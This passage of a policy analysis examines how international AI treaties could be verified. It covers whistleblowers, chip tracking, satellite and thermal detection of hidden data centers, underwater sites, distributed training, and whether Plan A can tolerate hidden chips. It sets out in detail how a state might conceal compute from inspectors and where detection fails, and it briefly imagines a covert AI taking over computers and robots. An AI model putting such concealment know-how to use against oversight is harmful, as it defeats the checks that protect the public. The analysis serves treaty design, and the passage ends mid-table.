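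*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviewing researchers in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. Under the MIRI treaty, the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This oversight protects the researcher from the foreign interviewers but could also discourage honest answers.

Intelligence services can gather evidence without the cooperation of the state being checked. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, including through satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. States with weaker services could rely on a powerful rival of the suspected state, since that rival has its own reasons to investigate thoroughly.

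A government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source, so it might be certain that its rival is cheating and still fail to convince anyone else. The MIRI treaty would create an office to receive such information in confidence, but would not oblige any state to provide it.

### Could one of these layers be enough?

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully implemented it. Whether whistleblowers could do so depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person decides independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does is calculated in the same way as the chance that random inspections find a violating chip.

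If 200 people each have a 1% chance of reporting, the probability of at least one report is about 87%. It falls to 18% if there are only 20 people, or if each of the 200 has a 0.1% chance.

Two hundred people is a realistic number for a large AI project. The paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, and OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors. These lists leave out many others who might notice something, such as data center staff. But a state could divide the work so that few participants understood its purpose.

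The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. All the participants work for the same state, which vets them in the same way and can threaten all their families. If one of them doesn't trust the verifier's channel, the others probably don't either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state's precautions stop everyone from reporting, and that otherwise each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the probability of detection with 200 people falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 50%.

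A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, since it may mean either that there is no violation or that everyone is too frightened to report one. Baker and colleagues' claim is therefore more convincing as a statement that people could report on any of the four subgoals than as a reason to rely on a single human layer.

Human sources may be most useful for finding hidden data centers, where monitoring devices on known chips cannot help. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers and officials would know about almost any kind of violation. A hidden data center also involves builders, maintenance crews, suppliers and finance or procurement staff, many of whom would have no personal stake in the forbidden project.

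### People as a supplement to hardware

Other designs rely less on people. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from personnel only alongside technical checks, and Cankaya's network taps and the FlexHEG are meant to produce evidence without human sources. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections, five protect whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work.

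Koopmanschap and Barten see human sources as one way to find chips that can't be located from sales records. They point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so this evidence gets weaker as the threshold for a violation falls. Wasil and colleagues treat a whistleblower's tip more as a starting point. Inspectors can use it to decide where to look, and financial records or other intelligence can then confirm or refute it.

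There are two good reasons to give people a larger part in verification. First, whistleblowers and interviewees can report whether a state is keeping loosely worded promises, such as a commitment to follow good safety practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as an advantage over most technical methods. Second, people can help protect the hardware, because a state trying to defeat a chip's security features might need people to find flaws, tamper with chips or alter a design at the factory, and any of them could reveal it. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to a chip's design.

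### Checking a ban on research

Verifying a ban on AI research depends on people much more than verifying a ban on large training runs does. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI treaty, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban but does not try to settle which research it should cover.

Research can leave very little hardware evidence. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The median total computation was around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can do in less than four days. Both figures are below the MIRI treaty's thresholds for approval and monitoring, so researchers could develop many new methods without breaking its rules on chips.

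Many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. Scher considers the treaty's check for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs especially valuable, although it would miss a new method used only on secret chips.

Scher sorts the mechanisms into four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal weighing of costs and benefits.

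| What the mechanisms target | Number | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, then intelligence on known high-risk people and organizations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Code review by AI, then resident auditors |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, then monitoring of what models read and write |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

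Resident auditors have a precedent in the US nuclear industry, where government inspectors have worked full-time at every power plant since 1978. Document checks rank lower. One would have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that their organization is doing no banned research. Scher expects this to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater. Another would require organizations to register research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but also make it harder to pass off a deliberate one as a mistake.

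The main documentary check on secret projects is an international search warrant, which ranks fifth of eight. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could find these records even if the experiments used very few chips.

There are few enough researchers to make interviews practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing each of them once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. Including the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would raise that to 280. The treaty also suggests tracking the jobs and whereabouts of researchers in sensitive fields, which is much more intrusive. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression.

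Even constant tracking might miss a very small group. Scher and colleagues concede that an attempt to develop a new kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. If each of five participants has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the probability of detection is about 5%.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems did more of the research, fewer people could report a violation. In the simple example, reducing a secret project from 200 people to 20 would lower the chance of a report from 87% to 18%. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it would need only chips once AI can do the research. AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than people.

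Close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people, so an agreement could require software to screen everything that models on declared chips read and write. This screening would not detect a model running on secret chips.

Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI replaces all the engineers, because someone would still have to lead the organization, build and maintain the data centers, and perhaps oversee the AI. Many of these people would know more about the buildings and chips than about the research, so their reports would be better evidence of a hidden data center than of a forbidden algorithm.

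Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training or never include it, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

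## How small a hidden data center can be and still be found

Attestation, network taps, compute accounting and re-execution all depend on the verifier already knowing about the hardware. An undeclared chip doesn't send the verifier signed reports, its traffic doesn't cross a tapped cable, and its hours aren't included in the compute accounts.

Undeclared chips have two sources. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips that no treaty register lists, and owners could leave some of them out of their declarations. Other chips could go missing later, during shipping, in storage or from a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become unworkable as an agreement's compute threshold falls. Smaller data centers look more like other buildings, and there are more buildings to check.

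### What the chip counts show

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and ownership. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million went to China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had traced about 15% of the world's chips to data centers it could identify.

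The unit is apparently the H100-equivalent rather than the physical chip, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the total. The 15% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counts 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of about 15 million delivered by late 2025. Those sites hold about 12% of the newer total of 20.2 million.

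Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips without tracing the chips themselves. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data center revenue, then divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. This gives a reasonable estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns, but it doesn't show which building any of them is in.

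Epoch AI estimates the number of chips without a named owner by subtracting one estimate from another, so a small error in either can change the result a lot. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips properly, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves out smaller chip designers and anything Nvidia sold before 2022, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

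A chip with no named owner isn't necessarily hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories, and firms that buy their own chips. The largest of those cloud companies, CoreWeave, runs 850 megawatts of data centers and rents them out. It is more dangerous to assume that a chip with a well-known owner isn't hidden, because an owner helping its government cheat could keep the chip in a secret building.

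Location is therefore a better measure than ownership, and the public record of locations has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that the database covered 46% of the AI compute in use on December 3, 2026, with a wide uncertainty range of 30–79%. A copy of the database from a few days earlier lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hasn't reached yet, since it has concentrated on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. The stock is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips worth about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the total stock of 20.2 million.

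According to the same page, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so the two countries would face different problems in checking each other. If American owners did not declare 1% of the US share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 145,000 would be missing. China would have to leave out about 7% of its share to hide as many.

### Chips that went missing

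The best evidence on diversion comes from US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI started with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted or disappeared. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. It then lowered the number to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment assumes that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI chose this rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is an educated guess. The resulting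 estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells, had a median of 700,000.

Not all smuggled chips are hidden. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, and many may be running in commercial data centers that China could declare if it joined an agreement. But the United States was trying to keep these chips out of China and probably still lost track of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. A treaty would give inspectors more access than export officials have, but a state might then be doing the smuggling.

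### What a search from above can find

A modern AI data center usually has three visible features: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI looks for the combination, because a warehouse or factory seldom has all three. The cooling equipment is the most informative, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building.

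Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs fade as a data center gets smaller, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Others with a similar electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | Several hundred to over 1,000 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
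| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Up to 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A data center with 10,000 H100s can stand out because its cooling plant is too big for its building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A data center with 1,000 H100s doesn't need cooling towers, which only make economic sense above 5–10 MW. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The MIRI treaty's limit is even lower, at 16 H100-equivalents, so nobody could enforce it by looking at buildings.

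The claim that satellites can find data centers above 10 MW rests mainly on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built. In its test sample, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

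The reported results give the share of data centers that the classifier caught, but a search also depends on how often it mistakes other buildings for data centers. If a country has a million commercial buildings and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, investigators get 1,000 false leads. They could rule out many of those with sharper images and public records. They would have far more false leads to check when looking for 1 MW data centers, because a hospital has the same chillers as a data center of that size.

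Epoch AI also reports a counterexample above 10,000 chips, a standard Amazon data center that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. But greater efficiency makes computing capacity easier to hide, because satellites detect signs of heat and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, work out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a 10 MW building with the same hardware would hold about 12,000.

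### Electricity, heat and other signals

Electricity records have the same problem with small sites, and large sites can also be hard to identify from them. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But a steady 10 MW load could also be a chemical plant, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. The number of data centers is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW, which probably misses many in China.

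A foreign verifier also needs the utility's cooperation to see electricity records, which leave out any power that a site generates for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see these records mainly as a complement to images. The verifier can check one source against the other, since a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power.

Thermal images can show whether a building is operating. The satellite company SatVu says its images show heat day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, according to DataCentreNews UK. Many other sites also give off heat, including the steelworks and cement kilns that SatVu proposes to monitor with the same images. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

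Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from two further methods. Intercepting a data center's internet traffic reveals little about training, because the chips exchange their gradients inside the building. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. They may be most useful for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras.

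### When a state is trying to hide it

These sizes apply only if the operator isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals a data center, a verifier can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult but don't exclude it. The range is their judgment from the physical signs, and they say their analysis of concealment needs more work.

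Another way to limit the possible size of a hidden cluster is to estimate how many chips could be missing. Many of the 4.5 million chips without a named company could probably be traced with more effort. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, and the largest hidden cluster could have no more than that many.

This limit seems too reassuring. It assumes that chips with known owners are where they should be, which is what a verifier has to check. It also comes from subtracting estimates that can shift by a million chips at once, as the Oracle correction showed. Even if the limit is right, a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000, each about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. What a state could do with a hidden cluster depends on the cluster's size and on how well the sites can work together.

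### Underwater data centers

Some researchers have suggested that a state might hide chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could do a frontier training run there on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice.

Underwater data centers exist, but they are small. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, that drew 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off the island of Hainan. By comparison, 100,000 H100s with their supporting equipment would need 150–200 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that housing them underwater would take 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any underwater capsule whose operation has been independently verified.

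Repairs are the main obstacle to running a data center undersea. Power and cooling are easier, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts and seawater is an excellent coolant. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many common repairs, such as cleaning or reconnecting an optical cable, must be done by hand. A state could install many spares instead, but Teague and colleagues expect that to be expensive and slow.

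They then consider how a verifier might find such a site:

- **Heat.** The water warms by an amount that depends on the site's heat output and how much water flows past. In most open coastal water, Teague and colleagues expect less than 0.3°C at the surface, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake the figure would be about 0.7°C, or up to 2.4°C in summer.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A sensor would probably have to be within 5–20 km to hear them, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so the verifier would need sonar images of the seabed to be sure.
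- **Construction.** Satellites can't see the capsules once they are underwater, but they can watch shipyards and ships. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a site would need. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to making the capsules.

The heat and sound estimates are rough, and the sound estimate could be off by 15 decibels either way. The construction evidence is stronger because it depends on counting ships and shipyards, but it helps only if someone is watching during construction. A site that a state finished before the agreement began might escape notice, although repair ships would have to keep returning to it.

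Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but an unlikely way to cheat, because a site underground or in an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to build and maintain. A verifier with a limited budget therefore has reason to spend most of it searching on land. Teague and colleagues still recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology and that treaty negotiators consider allowing underwater sensors.

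### Whether weak signals add up

An intelligence service would combine satellite images with purchase records, informants and intercepted messages, which together should reveal more than any single source. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, and Epoch AI's database shows how combining sources can work even when none of them are secret.

A *New York Times* report alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land with suitable buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. For other sites, they often get a precise address from the permits that local governments require for diesel generators. For the Abilene site, they had six separate estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. With such methods and mostly public sources, Epoch AI increased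 its coverage from about 15% of the world's AI compute to an estimated 46% in about a year.

However, none of those owners was hiding a data center. Companies announce their data centers and apply for permits, and the database is still mostly American. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. That is partly because it looks for the largest first, but 100 MW is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to start missing data centers. So the public search is mostly evidence that sites of around 100,000 H100s or more can be found when their owners aren't hiding them.

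Purchase records give better evidence about people who don't want their data centers found. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's survey of the company's sites counted about 86,000. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Customs data show a similar but larger gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports.

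A verifier can learn from gaps like these that chips are missing, but not where they went, and the gaps are often discovered late. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. Late detection is more useful to a prosecutor than to a verifier who has to find the chips before somebody finishes a training run.

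The signals also weaken together, because a smaller site has fewer staff, fewer purchases and less cooling equipment. Combining sources therefore helps least with the smallest sites, where the verifier needs it most. At least one source would plausibly reveal a site of 100,000 H100s, but the public evidence gives little reason to expect that for a site of 1,000. For sites between those sizes, detection depends heavily on informants and on what intelligence agencies can do, which Koopmanschap and Barten say is hard to judge from public information.

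A government could cheaply reduce part of this uncertainty by picking a few dozen ordinary data centers of between 1 and 20 MW that no public database lists, and asking an outside team to find them without help. The result would replace the current detection limit, which depends on four missed buildings, but it wouldn't show how well a determined state could hide a data center.

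## What undeclared chips could be used for, and how the designs respond

A hidden data center threatens an agreement if it can do something forbidden before anyone finds it. How long a forbidden training run takes depends on the number of chips and the agreement's limit. The table gives this time for each of the four proposals that set a training ban, with Grok 4's training run for comparison, at the working rate of 4×10^14 FLOP/s per H100.

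| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 1 day | 7 weeks | 3 months |

A low limit on training compute is far harder to police than a high one. A search could miss 10,000 well-hidden chips, but they would need eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP. If informants and spies had a 10% chance of exposing the site each year (an invented figure), they would have a 57% chance of doing so before the run finished. Reaching a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only three days, and the chance of exposure in that time would be less than one in a thousand. Under either limit, the verifier would also have some time to find the site while the state built and supplied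 it.

A low limit on training compute can be broken quickly, but breaking it does less damage. With 10,000 hidden chips, a state could violate the MIRI treaty in three days but would need four years to match the compute of a training run that xAI has already done. This leaves a long time between the first violation and a model more capable than today's, though that time shrinks as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

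### Why the dangerous amount falls

Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to force governments to lower their thresholds over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips would take four years to train a model as capable as Grok 4 if training started today, about five months if it started in two years, and 18 days if it started in four years. A state with hidden chips could therefore gain a lot by waiting, provided it learned about the better algorithms.

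A small hidden project might not be able to use all the algorithmic improvements that others find. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, the project would find few improvements itself, and other people's might help it less than the threefold figure suggests. Another commenter fears that researchers will publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Restrictions on large data centers would then do little good.

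Better chips let a state fit the same computing power into a smaller building. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of computing falls 30% a year. But chips that a state hid at the start of an agreement don't get faster, so this trend helps a cheater only if new chips also go missing or the state makes its own.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If dangerous models needed less compute, simpler chips might be enough, and a secret factory would become feasible. They would still expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centers that used its chips.

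Hidden chips also wear out. One critic of Plan A believes that most GPUs break after about five years of use, which would make an eight-year run difficult without replacements. Losses would be much slower at Avellar and Grunewald's rate of nine replacements per 2,000 chips each year, though that rate may not hold for old chips.

### Training across many sites

If a state can train one model at several sites, the size of each building matters less than the total number of hidden chips. The state could divide 100,000 H100s among 100 sites of about one megawatt, each with cooling equipment like a hospital's. A verifier able to find every data center with 10,000 chips could miss all 100 sites.

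The obstacle to training a model across many sites has been the volume of data the sites must exchange. Clark (2025) describes research at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold. Clark points out that distributed training would undermine an assumption behind much AI policy, that governments can control development by watching large data centers. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a hundredfold saving would cut the traffic of each group of chips from about 1,000 gigabits per second to about 10, which one optical fiber can carry.

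According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run by mid-2026 had reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, using proper AI chips in different places. If a frontier run is the size of Grok 4's, 0.1% is 5×10^23 FLOP. That is far below a limit of 10^27, but it is half the level at which the MIRI treaty bans training and 50 times the level at which a developer needs approval. A state with its own fiber lines could probably do better than anyone has so far.

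Phones and home computers pose a more remote risk. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, which no government could use in secret. The risk would grow if production boomed. If it were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A suggests capping it through tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

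MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. This is plausible for an operation spread across 100 sites, since every site needs chips, power and people, and an intelligence service might notice the gradient traffic between sites even if it were encrypted. The conclusion is less reassuring for runs just above MIRI's limit. A thousand chips can do 10^24 FLOP in a month, and a state could keep them in one or two ordinary buildings.

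### What the designs do about it

Harack and colleagues plan for the difficult case, in which distributed training works well. A state could then easily evade a rule that covered only the largest data centers, so the rules have to cover small ones too. This prevents a state from spreading a forbidden run over its small declared sites. It doesn't reveal undeclared sites, so they rely on satellites and intelligence to find those.

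The MIRI treaty is designed to keep hidden chips from becoming more useful. It gathers chips into monitored facilities early, so that fewer can be hidden, and restricts research so that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls more slowly. It also limits permitted training to well below the level that worries MIRI. If the research restrictions failed, though, the other two measures would delay the danger by only a few years.

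Baker and colleagues rely mainly on human sources and intelligence to find undeclared chips. Such methods work best against long projects with many participants, which suits their focus on thousands of chips running for months. In three months, 5,000 H100s do about 1.6×10^25 FLOP. Their design isn't meant to catch a run at MIRI's limit and probably wouldn't.

Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden and tries to make sure that they don't matter.

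### Plan A's missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. A training run using all of them could break every training ban in the table within about three months. So Plan A's tolerance for missing chips makes sense only if the danger comes from a hidden project overtaking the declared ones, not from one passing a fixed limit.

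Even 98.5% is an ambitious target. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, more than twice the 1.5% that target leaves out, though not all of those chips are hidden.

*Introducing Plan A* justifies the tolerance with a worst case, in which a rival has hidden 1.5% of its chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to reach the point where it could rapidly improve itself and give the rival a decisive advantage. Plan A therefore aims to finish its safety work within that time, between the deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040.

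The covert project is slow because it has so little compute. In Plan A's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The covert project has about 500,000. A member of the Plan A team gives the team's estimate in a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan. Even if the state had competently prepared to divert chips, the covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal.

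AI 2040 estimates, in its list of further research, that an AI project with ten times less compute would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship continues, an explosion that would take a leading company one year would take a covert project with 30 times less compute about 14 years, which fits the claim of more than a decade. But the ends of the 80% range give about 6 and 22 years, and six years would be well inside Plan A's window.

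The Plan A team estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project would match the best human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then. These are the team's best guesses. AI 2040 says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

### Running a model that already exists

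These training times don't matter if a state doesn't need to train a model. It could steal one from a declared data center, or use one whose developer has published the weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A small undeclared site could do a lot of work. By the throughput figures Cankaya uses, 256 H100-class chips produce about 385,000 tokens per second, enough to run about 7,700 copies of a model at once if each writes 50 tokens per second. A larger model would allow fewer copies. A site of this size would be practically impossible to find in overhead imagery, and it would not break any limit on training.

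How much this matters depends on what the copies do. If they compete with declared systems in research or business, 1.5% of the chips runs only about 1.5% of the copies. But if they search for ways into a power company's computers, the rival's larger number of copies may do little to protect the company. Plan A's calculation is about a race to superintelligence, so it doesn't show that a few hundred hidden chips are harmless. Under Cankaya's proposed rules, which also forbid certain uses of approved models, someone could use those chips to commit a serious violation on the first day.

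Plan A includes defenses against the theft of model weights. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and with searches for USB drives at the doors. AI 2040 leaves open whether governments could tell early on that such measures work. In the story, they become confident quickly and resume building larger models in January 2030. If they weren't confident, they could extend the pause, but the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether anyone can steal the weights.

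A covert project could also train its own model on a declared model's answers, a technique called *distillation*, which doesn't require stealing the declared model. Plan A would monitor and restrict what people ask its most capable models, and its team wants better ways to limit how much a covert project could gain from distillation.

A state can use published models without stealing them. Plan A would stop companies from training new ones after 2030, but it would not involve tracking down copies of those already released. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten expected published models to catch up within 6 to 12 months with Mythos, a potentially dangerous model that Anthropic was then keeping from the public. By the time an agreement began, a state might not need to steal a model for many of the uses a treaty would forbid.

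### Whether a small covert project is tolerable

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the problem that determines whether verification succeeds. If inspectors can't find hidden data centers, they monitor only the compute that states choose to show them. Progress on detection may be harder than on the other problems, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should work mainly on it. The Plan A team thinks verification can succeed without finding everything, as long as the hidden project stays far behind.

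Koopmanschap and Barten's view fits a halt better, because the declared projects make no progress during one. Even the Plan A team partly accepts this. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, the team argues that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a full shutdown. It imagines a world in 2040 where talks about restarting AI development still haven't concluded, and where a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

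A critic in the same discussion draws the opposite conclusion and would have governments destroy many of the existing GPUs and the factories that make them, which would take an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The critic thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, and that the major powers would then probably bomb it. If the project did produce a very capable AI, that AI would have few computers and robots to take over, whereas under Plan A enormous data centers, a robot economy and drone armies would already be in place.

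Another participant answers that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain by secretly exceeding it a little. The 70% is also a guess. But the critic's point about robots and data centers is a good one, because Plan A's comparison of chip numbers covers how fast a covert project could advance but not how much it could do with its lead.

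The declared projects must also keep advancing for a covert one to stay behind. Plan A would pause them in the mid-2030s, when their models are about as capable as the best human experts, and a covert project could use the years of the pause to catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that detection would have improved by then, thanks to better lie detectors and AI systems that can inspect private data without revealing it. That may happen, but lie detectors have a poor record so far.

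Plan A's openness gives a covert project another advantage. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and governments would then decide which were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, points out that a state that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost instantly. Davidson uses "dry tinder" to mean this growing stock of algorithms and the growing stock of chips that the rules hold back. Forethought, which published the essay, expects that if the deal collapsed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if Plan A had never happened.

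Plan A tries to limit what a covert project could do with undeclared chips by getting most of its progress from more chips instead of better algorithms, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's creators, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because transparency alone wouldn't achieve it. AI 2040 also acknowledges that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. The MIRI treaty limits both, which leaves less for a covert project to copy but requires governments to police research.

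Even a harmless amount of hidden compute could cause trouble, because neither side would know how much the other had. Plan A's main deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can disable the other's declared AI chips but expects retaliation in kind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, notes that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. The critique also finds no procedure for settling such a dispute before one country disables the other's chips.

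War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and that each additional check may expose more secrets. An official defending Plan A would have to tell them that the rival might have 300,000 hidden chips and that this was acceptable. The 50% chance of the deal failing and the 10% chance of a covert project succeeding are not independent, since suspicion of a covert project could cause the deal to fail even if no such project existed.

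## What each design asks the parties to trust

A state may suspect its rival of hiding chips, but even when a declared data center passes inspection, the state has to trust that nobody rigged the chips, the building or the computer that produced the result. The table shows what five of the designs rely on.

| What the parties must trust | Shavit | Petrie and colleagues (FlexHEG) | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
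|---|---|---|---|---|---|
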